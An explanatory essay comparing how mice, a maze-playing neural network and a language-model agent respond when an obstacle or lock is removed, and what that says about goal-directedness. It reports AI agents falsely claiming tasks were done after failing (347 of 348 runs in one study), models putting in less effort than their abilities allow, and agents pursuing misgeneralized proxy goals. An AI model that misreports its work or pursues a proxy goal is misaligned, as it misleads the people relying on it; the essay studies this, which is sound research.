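The Q-learning program can't learn a route without a reward, so it had nothing useful stored when the shelter appeared. The successor program and the gradual planner learn about space even without a reward, so they had already learned the way round the wall and used it as soon as the shelter appeared. The immediate planner took the direct route in both conditions because its map was nearly always current.

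None of the programs behaved like the mice. Any program that updated fast enough to run straight to the shelter in the second condition also ran straight there in the first. The mice could evidently find the direct route, but often didn't take it if another route had already worked for them.

To fit both results, Shamash and colleagues combined two of the programs. Their two-system agent takes the action its Q-learning part recommends if that action's stored value is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the immediate planner to find a new route. If a shelter was present during exploration, the stored detour has a high value, so the agent takes it and doesn't use the planner. If there was no shelter then, no action has a high value, so the agent uses the planner and takes the direct route.

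If mice work like this, the removed-obstacle test misses an ability they have. The detour still gets the mouse to safety, so the detour's stored value stays high and nothing prompts the mouse to look for a better route. A mouse whose old route had stopped working might look far more capable.

Mice can take new routes in other tasks. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, a preprint by Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), describes mice finding their way through complex mazes in which both the start and the goal changed on every trial. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* reports that mice trained to find food at two sites, one after the other, could travel between the sites by a path they had never practised. Neither result shows that a fleeing mouse plans, but both make it harder to treat a run to where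 a wall's edge used to be as proof that it can't.

The direct runs don't prove planning either. The researchers point out that the fast part of their agent could instead be an instinct to run directly towards a recently visited shelter. Such an instinct would produce the same paths and fit better with what is known about how rodents escape.

The two-system agent is still a proposal. Its designers built it to fit results they already had, so the fit is weak evidence that mice have two such systems. A better test would be predicting when a mouse will switch between them. The researchers discuss alternatives to their simple threshold, such as relying on whichever system is less uncertain about the values of its actions, but their experiments do not settle which is right.

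### Whether the detour is a habit

Habit is the most obvious explanation for all this, but Shamash and colleagues give three reasons to think it is not the whole explanation. If the mouse is acting from habit, it runs to the edge again because doing so ended well before. The researchers accept that this could explain why the detour outlasts the wall, since the old response would not yet have had time to die out. Habit could even explain why interrupting runs from the edge to the shelter made no difference, if reaching the edge had become rewarding in itself.

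Mice remember a place rather than a movement. In the 2021 study, the researchers tried to predict each escape from whichever earlier run had begun with the most similar turn. This worked almost perfectly in narrow corridors, where the mouse had little choice of path (a correlation of 0.98), but not at all on the open platform (−0.03). The mice turned by different amounts to reach the same location, which rules out a fixed sequence of movements.

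They also argue that one or two practice runs are too few to form a habit, because even simple training with rewards usually takes tens of trials. This is less persuasive, because they suggest that mice may learn unusually quickly from certain actions, such as running towards a prominent object, and a habit could form quickly in the same way.

The researchers' main argument is that a mouse's position on the platform predicted its choice, while its distance from earlier practice runs did not. This is evidence against a habit tied to one exact starting spot, but it doesn't rule out a stored response tied to a whole region.

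A learner of that kind did well in their simulations. When the researchers added the laser's invisible line to the grid as a one-way barrier, ordinary Q-learning found a winding route around both the barrier and the wall, which the mice never did. So the researchers divided the grid into ten regions and had a Q-learning program store values for moving between them, such as "go from the threat zone to the edge of the wall". When the barrier blocked practice runs from the threat zone but not from nearby, this program still ran directly to the edge 94% of the time, as the mice tended to, because a value learned from one square applied to the whole region.

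This program uses a map to decide which region it is in, but it does not search the map for a route. The researchers likewise say that explaining the mouse data requires an internal map of space but not a search through it. Their evidence therefore weighs against the explanation that the mouse is repeating a habitual body movement, but it does not show whether the mouse plans.

The 2023 study also leaves open whether the detour is a habit in the strict sense, insensitive to the value of its outcome. An experimenter could test this by letting mice learn the edge, then moving the shelter or making it unpleasant, and seeing whether they still ran to the edge. None of the study's experiments did this. The 2021 experiment without a shelter shows that mice need a shelter to learn the subgoal, but not that they would abandon the subgoal if the shelter lost its value.

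### How much the old route costs

Shamash and colleagues also suggest that the mice may have been weighing costs and benefits. They ran to the old edge mostly from places where that route was almost as short as the direct one. Some rough geometry shows how much this varies. Suppose the shelter entrance is 40 cm beyond the middle of the wall's old position, and the left end of the wall was 25 cm from the middle:

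| Starting point | Direct route | Route by the old left end | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm back, on the midline | 80 cm | 94 cm | 18% |
| 40 cm back, 20 cm to the left | 82 cm | 87 cm | 6% |
| 10 cm back, on the midline | 50 cm | 74 cm | 48% |

From the far left of the platform, the old route is about 5 cm longer than the direct one. If working out a new route takes even a moment, running the old one might get the mouse to safety sooner. From just in front of where the wall used to be, the old route is nearly 50% longer, and there the mice ran straight to the shelter.

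On this account, the mice that failed the test may have been choosing sensibly, and some may have compared the two routes before choosing the old one. But the same pattern could arise without any comparison. The researchers suggest that mice might rely on memory only when they are too far away to use nearby visual cues, or might divide the platform into regions and store a different response for each. All three explanations predict more runs to the old edge from the back of the platform.

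An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the length of the detour while keeping the starting point the same, for example by using a longer wall. If mice take the extra distance into account, they should abandon the old edge more often when it lies further out of their way. In any case, a much longer detour should make the result of the removed-obstacle test clearer, because an agent that saves only 5 cm by switching has little reason to switch.

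## A maze-solving network that collects keys when nothing is locked

Shamash and colleagues had to infer what a mouse had stored from the path it ran. A researcher studying a trained neural network can read every number inside it while it runs, and change some of them to see how the network's behaviour changes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes such a study of a network that plays a maze game called Heist. It summarises a master's thesis that Jonathan Shock supervised at the University of Cape Town.

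A full Heist level contains three keys, three locks and a gem. The player must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order, and open the matching lock with each, before it can reach the gem and end the level. Some levels have fewer keys and locks, and in the simplest, which have none, the player just walks to the gem. In the standard version of the game, the gem earns 10 points and the keys earn nothing.

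The player in this study was a convolutional network, which chooses a move by passing a picture of the maze through layers of filters. It had five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new mazes, so it couldn't rely on memorised routes, and it reached an average score of 9.99.

The researcher then put the network in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each of its four arms. The network could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

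This is a much worse detour than the mice took. If each arm were five squares long and the network started in the middle, the gem would be five steps away, while fetching all three keys first would take 35 steps. The network had plenty of reason to go direct. (The 93% counts only the first item. The summary describes a bias towards the whole sequence, but doesn't say how often the network completed it.)

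### Three explanations for the blue key

The network may have learned to go to items in a fixed order: blue key, green key, red key, gem. This order led to the gem in every training level. Because the network's only input is the current picture and it has no memory of earlier ones, the order would have to work as a rule such as "go to the first item on the list that is still in the maze". The rule doesn't depend on locks, which made no difference in training because a maze with a blue key also had a blue lock.

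Alternatively, the keys may have a leftover value, meaning that the network now pursues them for their own sake, even when they open nothing, because collecting them so often led to the gem. With a stored order, by contrast, a key is only a step on the way to the gem.

Alternatively, the network's behaviour may not reflect any goal, since it had never encountered keys without locks.

An observer who assumes the network acts efficiently will choose the leftover-value explanation. Suppose she thinks the network is equally likely to be after the gem or after keys, and expects an efficient agent to go the wrong way on 5% of trials. An agent after the gem would take the blue key first on fewer than 2% of trials, because its mistakes would be spread over three keys. An agent that liked all keys equally would take the blue one first on about 32%. One blue-first trial therefore makes keys 19 times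 as likely as the gem to be the goal, and a second makes them 361 times as likely.

Her arithmetic is fine, but she has left out the possibility that the network reaches the gem by an outdated sequence of steps. Her assumption of efficient action rules it out. She ends up confident that collecting keys is a goal of the network, when it may not be. She would face the same problem with a language-model agent that picked up a key when there was no door to open.

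Even on her own terms, the result is a little strange, because an agent that liked all keys equally would not take the blue one first 93% of the time. She has to add that it likes blue best, which is the key that training required first. A stored order explains this without an extra assumption. If keys had gained value by being close to the reward, the red key should have gained the most, because it was the last key before the gem. But blue keys appeared in more levels than red ones, which could have raised their value, so this argument is suggestive at best.

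The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the keys:

| Change to the lock-free maze | Stored order | Leftover value | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the keys around | Blue first, wherever it is | Keys first, with nearer ones favoured | No stable pattern |
| Make the blue key costly by putting it far away | Still blue first | A nearer item first, if the blue key is far enough away | No clear effect of distance |
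| Remove only the blue key | Green first | Whichever remaining key offers the best mix of value and distance | Hard to predict |
| Remove all the keys | Straight to the gem | Straight to the gem, if it has value too | Straight to the gem, since training included such mazes |

Removing all the keys wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because they all predict the same result. Giving a key a disadvantage is more informative, as long as the network's input shows that disadvantage. Deducting points for each key wouldn't affect the trained network's behavior, because it doesn't receive its score as input or learn from it.

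The cross maze is a weak version of the distance test, because the researcher randomised the items' positions within the arms. The network still took the blue key first on nearly every trial, so small differences in distance evidently didn't matter much. This supports the idea of a stored order, although a network that valued blue keys very highly, or ignored distance altogether, would behave the same way.

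### Marks on the maze

Each convolutional layer contains a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, each corresponding roughly to a place in the picture of the maze.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, an earlier study of a network that looked for cheese, found channels that tracked the cheese. The Heist researcher looked for similar channels by swapping the item at the end of a T-shaped maze while keeping the network's path the same. The later layers showed few signs of a separate channel for each item. The same channels responded to all the items, and their activations rose and fell together (with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two layers) but at different levels.

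These levels also changed during a normal game. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze the network still had to visit. When it collected an item, the activations around that item jumped to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 by the end. The thesis summary describes this as suppression of future objectives, with the suppression lifting as the network completes each one.

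To test whether these activations affected the network's choices, the researcher set them to zero in three arms of the cross maze, leaving the arm with the green key untouched. The network could still walk anywhere, but it always went to the untouched arm. When the researcher shuffled the items between arms, the network still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whatever they contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time.

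The negative activations seem to work like marks on places the network has yet to visit. When they were set to zero, the network stayed away from the target, as it would from a part of the maze it had already dealt with. "Suppression" may not be the best word for this, because if the negative activations were holding the target back, setting them to zero should have made the network more likely to go there.

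The researcher could also redirect the network by adding the same number to every activation in a layer:

| Layer | Number added | Item taken first |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Late | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Early | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Early | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in a game, when the network has already collected the blue key and the green one comes next. The network then goes for the green key, as we would expect if it had stored an order. Adding a negative number should make the activations look like those from the start of a game, but the network then goes for the red key, which normally comes last. The summary gives no firm explanation for this. According to the summary, it is also hard to predict which number will lead to which item.

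### What the activations can settle

The network probably wasn't confused in the sense of behaving erratically, since it navigated the cross maze competently and the marks that guide it in ordinary levels also worked there. It might still have failed to detect that the locks were missing and treated the maze as an ordinary level. In practice, that would be hard to distinguish from following a stored order.

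Leftover value is harder to rule out, because a mark that disappears when the network collects a key could mean either that the network has completed a step on a list or that it has got something it valued.

The researcher also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer. The probes identified the network's current target with 99.3% accuracy in a middle layer. They were much less accurate at predicting the direction it should move in, peaking at 67.3% in a later layer. So the network seems to select a target before it computes how to get there, and there is no sign that it compares routes first. This fits a stored order well, but a network could also select its target by a learned value.

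*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a preliminary study of another small agent, makes stored responses a little more plausible. The study looked for goal-directed reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal, but instead found "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes".

The network estimates future reward as well as choosing moves, but a jump in that estimate when it picked up a useless key would not settle whether it valued the key. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) found that these estimates can be inconsistent with behaviour. It describes an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The part of the agent that predicted reward gave its highest estimate when the agent was touching that wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the part that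 chose moves kept the agent going right, straight through the wall, all 114 times it got there.

The Heist results come from one game and one unusually small network, and mostly from a single saved version of that network. The researcher also found the marks in other saved versions, but the details of individual channels differed. Adding a number to a whole layer produces activations that don't occur in normal play, so it may redirect the network through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. The zeroing experiment is better evidence because zero is within the normal range of activations.

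The summary also gives no blue-first rate for mazes in which the items have swapped arms. If the blue key was usually in the same arm, some of the 93% could reflect a preference for one direction.

### Surplus keys

Leftover value is plausible. In another experiment from 2022, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, in which any key opens any chest and only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

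These keys had no fixed order, so a stored sequence of colours can't explain the result. An attraction to keys explains it better, especially the attempts to reach the inventory, but so would a simple rule such as "if you see a key, go to it". Langosco and colleagues present key-gathering as a hypothesis and acknowledge that other objectives might fit. They ran further experiments to distinguish between two such hypotheses for the coin game, but not for this game.

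*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may not correct this kind of behaviour. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and a share α of training levels reward the intended goal but penalise a substitute, such as collecting keys. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If such levels are rare, the agent can score almost perfectly with the wrong goal. In the paper's version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until about 10% of the levels had surplus keys.

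In the Heist network's training, α was zero. No level contained a key that the network didn't need, so neither a stored order nor a leftover value would have hurt its performance.

### Values that outlast their training

If keys can acquire a value of their own, some trained agents should keep pursuing things that no longer earn a reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this in small mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object each, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second kind of object, producing another 96 agents.

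Next they put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and included colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

To see whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players. If A scores a points and B scores b, the model predicts that the agent will choose A with probability

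1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could fit its choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

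After the second stage of training, the agents still favoured some colours and shapes from the first stage, even when these were no longer part of the goal.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In a simplified version, training adds equally to the current goal's colour and shape until their sum reaches a fixed level. If that level is 4 and everything starts at 0, the values change like this:

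| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, the red cross is still worth 4 because nothing in the second stage lowered its value. In the third row, the cross shape was already worth 2, so the new goal's value had to rise by only 2 points, and black gained only 1. Brown and Young's agents also kept their old values, and they learned to value a new feature less when they already valued another feature of the same goal. In the full model, some features also gain value faster than others, and value can spread from one feature to another.

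Each agent had only one training run, and all of them used the same type of network and learning method, although the large number of agents makes a fluke less likely. A version of the model that ignored the order of the two stages fitted almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

These results make leftover value a serious possibility for the Heist network, but they don't show that its keys have any. Brown and Young's agents had been rewarded for reaching the objects they kept favouring. The Heist network was never rewarded for collecting a key, so any value it places on keys must have come from the gem that followed.

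Coherent choices don't establish that the network values the keys either, because it could be following a stored order. If it always went for the blue key before the green, the green before the red, and the red before the gem, its scores would be perfectly consistent even if it valued none of the keys.

A stored order still explains the Heist result better, because it predicts which key comes first and fits the way the marks disappear as the game progresses. In training, the network found the gem wherever the game put it. If the stored-order explanation is correct, the lock-free maze gave a false negative, because in the cross maze the network was still following the sequence that had always led to the gem.

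## A language-model agent and a key with no door

A language model reads text and produces more of it. To turn one into an agent, a programmer describes a situation in the prompt, asks for an action, carries it out and describes the new situation in the next prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to send GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, through a series of mazes. In one test they removed a locked door but left its key in the maze, much as the Heist network faced keys with no locks.

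### One move per prompt

The model received each maze as a grid of symbols that showed the walls, the goal and its own position. The prompt explained the symbols, instructed the model to take as few steps as possible, and asked for a single move. The next prompt contained the updated grid but no record of earlier moves, so the model had to work out every step afresh.

The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor (0) to a maze with no loops (1). They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each, which makes 3,000 runs. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

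They found the best moves with A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest routes. Their main measure was the share of the agent's moves that were optimal from the square it was on. Under this measure, the extra steps needed to make up for a wrong move still count as optimal. If the goal is ten steps away and the agent steps the wrong way once, it needs eleven more steps, so 11 of its 12 moves count as optimal.

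Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It also fell from 100% on open floors to 84.4% at a density of 0.8 and 66.6% in mazes with no loops. The agent's choices varied more from run to run on harder grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a preference for some direction.

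Wrong moves in a large, crowded maze probably reflect a lack of ability. The door test is easier to interpret because the agent could nearly always solve the maze used in that test.

### Taking the door away

In the original maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent picked up the key by walking onto its square, and could then open the door by walking up to it. In the changed version there was no door, so the key had no use. The researchers made 100 runs of each kind, with a limit of 30 steps:

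| | Key and locked door | Key but no door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Collected the key | 100% | 17% |
| Non-optimal moves that went towards the key | Not applicable | 75% |

An agent that always fetched the key before heading for the goal would have collected it in every run. This one left it behind in 83% of runs, so it mostly passed the changed-constraint test. The difference in success is about one run, so nearly all the runs with a useless pickup still ended at the goal. An observer who took one of these pickups as evidence that the agent was not pursuing the goal would be making a false-negative error.

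Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key was an effective distractor. That may be right, but the 17% is hard to interpret because they do not say whether the key ever lay on a shortest route. If it did, the agent could have picked it up without a detour.

The accuracy figure isn't enough to answer this. If all the wrong moves came from the 17% of runs with a pickup, about one move in six would have been wrong in those runs, enough for a real detour. But accuracy varied widely between runs (a spread of 11.1 percentage points), so much of the lost accuracy may come from a few bad runs.

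The 75% is hard to interpret because the researchers don't give a baseline. In a corridor with the goal at one end and the key at the other, every step away from the goal is a step towards the key, so even an agent that ignored the key would score 100%. On an open floor the figure might be nearer 50%. The researchers could have estimated the baseline by running the same maze without a key and counting how many wrong moves went towards the square where the key had been. Since runs were short and the agent rarely made mistakes, the 75% probably comes from only a few dozen moves.

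In the maze with a door, 99.2% of the agent's moves were optimal after it took the key and opened the door. This is slightly better than the 97.2% it managed with a useless key in view, as we would expect if the useless key distracted it. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the agent started from a different place.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games it read about in training. A simpler explanation could be the wording of the prompt. They give a single prompt for all their key mazes, which explains how keys and doors work and includes a reminder, marked as important, that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. If the model read this before every move, it would not be surprising if it sometimes went for the key. An experimenter could test this by removing those instructions, or by replacing the key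 with an object that the prompt describes as decoration.

### Two routes of equal length

Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This suggests a bias towards keys but not inefficiency, because even an agent that always took the route with the key would be perfectly efficient.

When two routes are equally long, a very slight preference can decide between them. Someone who walks to work past a bakery instead of taking an equally quick street may not be willing to walk an extra minute for the smell of bread. To measure how strongly the key attracts the agent, an experimenter could lengthen the key route two steps at a time until the agent stops taking it.

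This experiment did include a matched control, an identical maze without the key, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent took the same route there. If the agent took that route 60% of the time without the key, the key would account for only about seven percentage points.

The researchers report that paired runs with and without the key shared on average 65.6% of the squares that either run visited, and they attribute the differences between the paths to the key. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs without a key would also differ, and the researchers don't report by how much. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

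### No practised detour

The mice had run round a wall before it disappeared. GPT-OSS-20B had no earlier experience of the door, because each run began with a new prompt and the model did not learn between runs. It therefore had no practised detour to keep using in that maze.

Passing the test is therefore less impressive for this agent than for a mouse. The agent had to find a route on a complete, up-to-date map, but it did not have to notice a change or override something that had worked before.

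Its failures also look different from those of an agent repeating a trained order. The Heist network took the blue key first on nearly every trial. An agent drawn by a cue should be less consistent, and more likely to go for a key that is close or roughly on its way. The 17% pickup rate fits the second pattern better, although the researchers don't report how the rate varied with distance.

A language-model agent can have a practised method if its prompt includes its own history. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with six models and three small services they built: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. An agent first completed a job, such as scheduling a meeting. The researchers then changed the service without telling the agent and gave it a similar job in the same conversation. For example, they renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests".

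When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier job succeeded on 88–100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents whose experience came from before the change succeeded on 26–49%. They often wrote "attendees" even when their tool definition listed "guests". The service accepted the request and ignored the unknown field. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that the job was done.

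This experiment differs from a removed-obstacle test because the change broke the old method instead of opening a better one. The mice's old detour still worked, whereas these agents failed at the user's task. But the experiment shows that a language model can repeat an outdated method after a single success, without further training. If Arghal and colleagues had let their agent solve the maze with the door several times, kept those runs in the prompt and then removed the door, the agent might have collected the key far more often.

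### Lack of ability or lack of effort

When the maze agent makes a wrong move, it may not know the right one, or it may be able to find the right one but not try. Comparing its route with the optimal one can't distinguish these cases. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly objects that defining goal-directedness by optimal behaviour causes problems when the agent can't reach the goal.

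Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose comparing an agent with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it solves the task badly.

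In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was off by about 10% of the block's height. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding the model's typical errors to the true heights, picking the two blocks that looked tallest and recording the tower's true height.

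Suppose there are four blocks, 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm tall. Two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and the two tallest make a 17 cm one. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.35 cm, it scores 1.35 / 1.8 = 0.75, which is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measurements allow.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then went ahead after taking one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

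The score is based on the assumptions that the model understands how the small tasks combine into the large one and that it tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. If it tries less hard on the small tasks, the researchers will underestimate its ability. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be sacrificing some accuracy to be brief and quick, as a person might.

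This approach would help with the maze. The agent's accuracy in the same maze without a key would be a reasonable estimate of its ability, and we could attribute any drop in accuracy with the key present to the key. Arghal and colleagues have this control only for the two-path maze, where accuracy was slightly higher with the key than without it (76.0% against 74.3%).

### Reading the maze from the model's activations

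Arghal and colleagues looked for a different explanation of the wrong moves. The model might have moved sensibly according to an inaccurate internal map of the maze, just as Dyna-Q planned well with an outdated one.

To recover this map, they trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to identify what was in each square. The best kind of probe was right for about 70% of squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but often missed walls. The probes' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning and was about to give its move.

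The researchers then computed the shortest routes on each decoded map and checked how well the agent's moves fitted them:

| Grid size | Moves optimal in the real maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
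| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of its failures to a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but again there is no comparison with chance. When the goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so even a random move would fit the map half the time. The agent's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map at every size, which suggests the probe missed information the model was using. The researchers think this is partly because they reduced a blurry map to a single square each for the agent and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed up to ten candidate positions, but this also gave each move more chances to count as right.

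Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the agent's reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time from the activations before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Beating random guessing is weak evidence that the model had a plan, because moves in a maze are not random. If the goal is up and to the right, the next few moves will probably be up and right, so a decoder could beat random guessing by reading only the rough direction of the goal. The model also chose each later move from a new prompt, without access to its earlier activations, so any plan it made at the first step could not have guided the second. At most, it made a similar plan again at each step.

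A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it to choose a move. To test whether it does, the researchers swapped activations between pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. None of the 456 single-layer swaps changed the model's move. The move did change when they replaced every layer at once, either at the grid symbols or just before the answer. But that is close to showing the model the other maze or copying in that maze's answer, so it reveals little about which representation mattered.

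*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test on an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. In levels with a short and a long route, the agent normally took the short one. The researchers edited its activations to represent a plan to avoid the short route and take the long one. If such an edit changes the agent's route, that is evidence that the agent acts on the decoded plan. Arghal and colleagues have no comparable evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, so its mostly efficient routes don't establish that it compares possible routes before moving.

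### Stronger models

GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, and the researchers ran it at its low reasoning setting because it often failed to finish reasoning about large, crowded grids. There appears to be no published 2026 test that removes an obstacle in the same way for a stronger model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the same set-up, but with a fixed maze in which a locked door blocks the route to the goal.

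In a related experiment in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added a shortcut rather than removing an obstacle, by placing complete task solutions where agents were likely to find them. In 97.5% of runs on one set of everyday computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the maze agent, saw a description of a command that would return the solution. It used the command in only 0.5% of runs.

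On another set of tasks, when the same model found a ready-made solution, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. The maze agent might likewise ignore useless keys more reliably if it reasoned for longer. But a model may also leave a ready-made solution alone because it has learned not to cheat, in which case we can infer little about its ability to find shortcuts.

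Edited puzzles come closer to removing a constraint. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed famous puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models often gave the original solution anyway, as if the constraint were still there. But the people editing the puzzles were told to keep only those that still fooled large models, so the failure rate on this set doesn't measure how often models make the mistake in general. *GIM* (2026) includes a river-crossing puzzle with altered weights and rules. Four frontier models did fairly well on it, averaging 80% of the marks, but this is only one puzzle.

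Other recent tests take away a working route. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocks some of the tools an agent could use and finds that agents do much worse when only a long route remains. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several interchangeable groups of tools and, without telling them, changed which group worked. When the only reliable group was one it had never needed, GPT-5.5 still completed the task on 87% of turns, largely by calling several groups at once, including those that no longer worked. An observer who counted only completed tasks would wrongly conclude that it had switched to the new tools.

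## A trained agent that is efficient only on its usual paths

The mice and probably the Heist network failed the removed-obstacle test while still pursuing their goals. An agent can also pass the test after losing track of which goal it should pursue. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents that went efficiently to the right place only while they stayed on their usual paths.

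### The Frozen T-maze

The Frozen T-maze has two ends, one green and one purple. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows which end is the right one. The agent sees its location at every step, and it can remember the signal because its network receives a stack of recent observations as input.

The agent earns 1 point for reaching the matching end and loses 1 point for reaching the other end. It also loses 0.1 points for each step, which encourages it to take the shortest route.

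With practice, the agent learns to reach the correct end without remembering the signal, which it would seem to need all the way there. It moves up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows a separate path to each end. From the first move on, its location shows what the signal was, so an agent on the upper path can go to the green end.

Suau and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy using only runs the current policy has just produced. They then added a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that had seen green was now on the path it usually took after seeing purple and could no longer choose the correct end.

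Suau and colleagues plot the drop in score as a curve averaged over ten training runs, but don't state its size. The rewards give a sense of how large it could be. An agent that guessed would score 1 point less per run, on average, than one that always chose correctly, and an agent that always chose the wrong end would score 2 points less.

Scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths, while scores on the ordinary maze stayed high, so the agents had not simply failed to learn the task.

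To see what had changed, the researchers gave the network the same stack of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its choice of action differed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's choice at the top right of the maze, late in its route. By 100,000 steps, this influence had disappeared, and the signal mattered mainly at the start.

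### How a policy makes information unnecessary

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. They describe each state of the maze by a set of variables, which here includes every location, signal and action so far. A representation keeps only some of these variables.

A representation is Markov if its variables are enough to predict the reward and what the representation will contain next, for every state and action. In the T-maze, the smallest such representation contains the original signal and the current location.

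A representation is π-Markov if it meets the same standard only for the states that a particular policy, π, visits and the actions that π takes. Under the agent's usual policy, location alone is enough after the first move:

| Signal | Path | Does the usual policy produce this? | Right end | End that location predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Upper | Yes | Green | Green |
| Purple | Lower | Yes | Purple | Purple |
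| Green | Lower | No | Green | Purple |
| Purple | Upper | No | Purple | Green |

Only the last two rows require the signal, and the agent never encounters them. A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a Markov one, and it can need fewer because it has fewer cases to tell apart. In the extreme, an agent that always stays where it is needs no variables, since nothing ever changes.

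The definition of policy confounding compares what an observer would predict from watching the agent with what would happen if someone put the agent there. If R is the reward and L the location, then in the T-maze

R(L = green end) = +1

R(do(L = green end)) = +1 or −1

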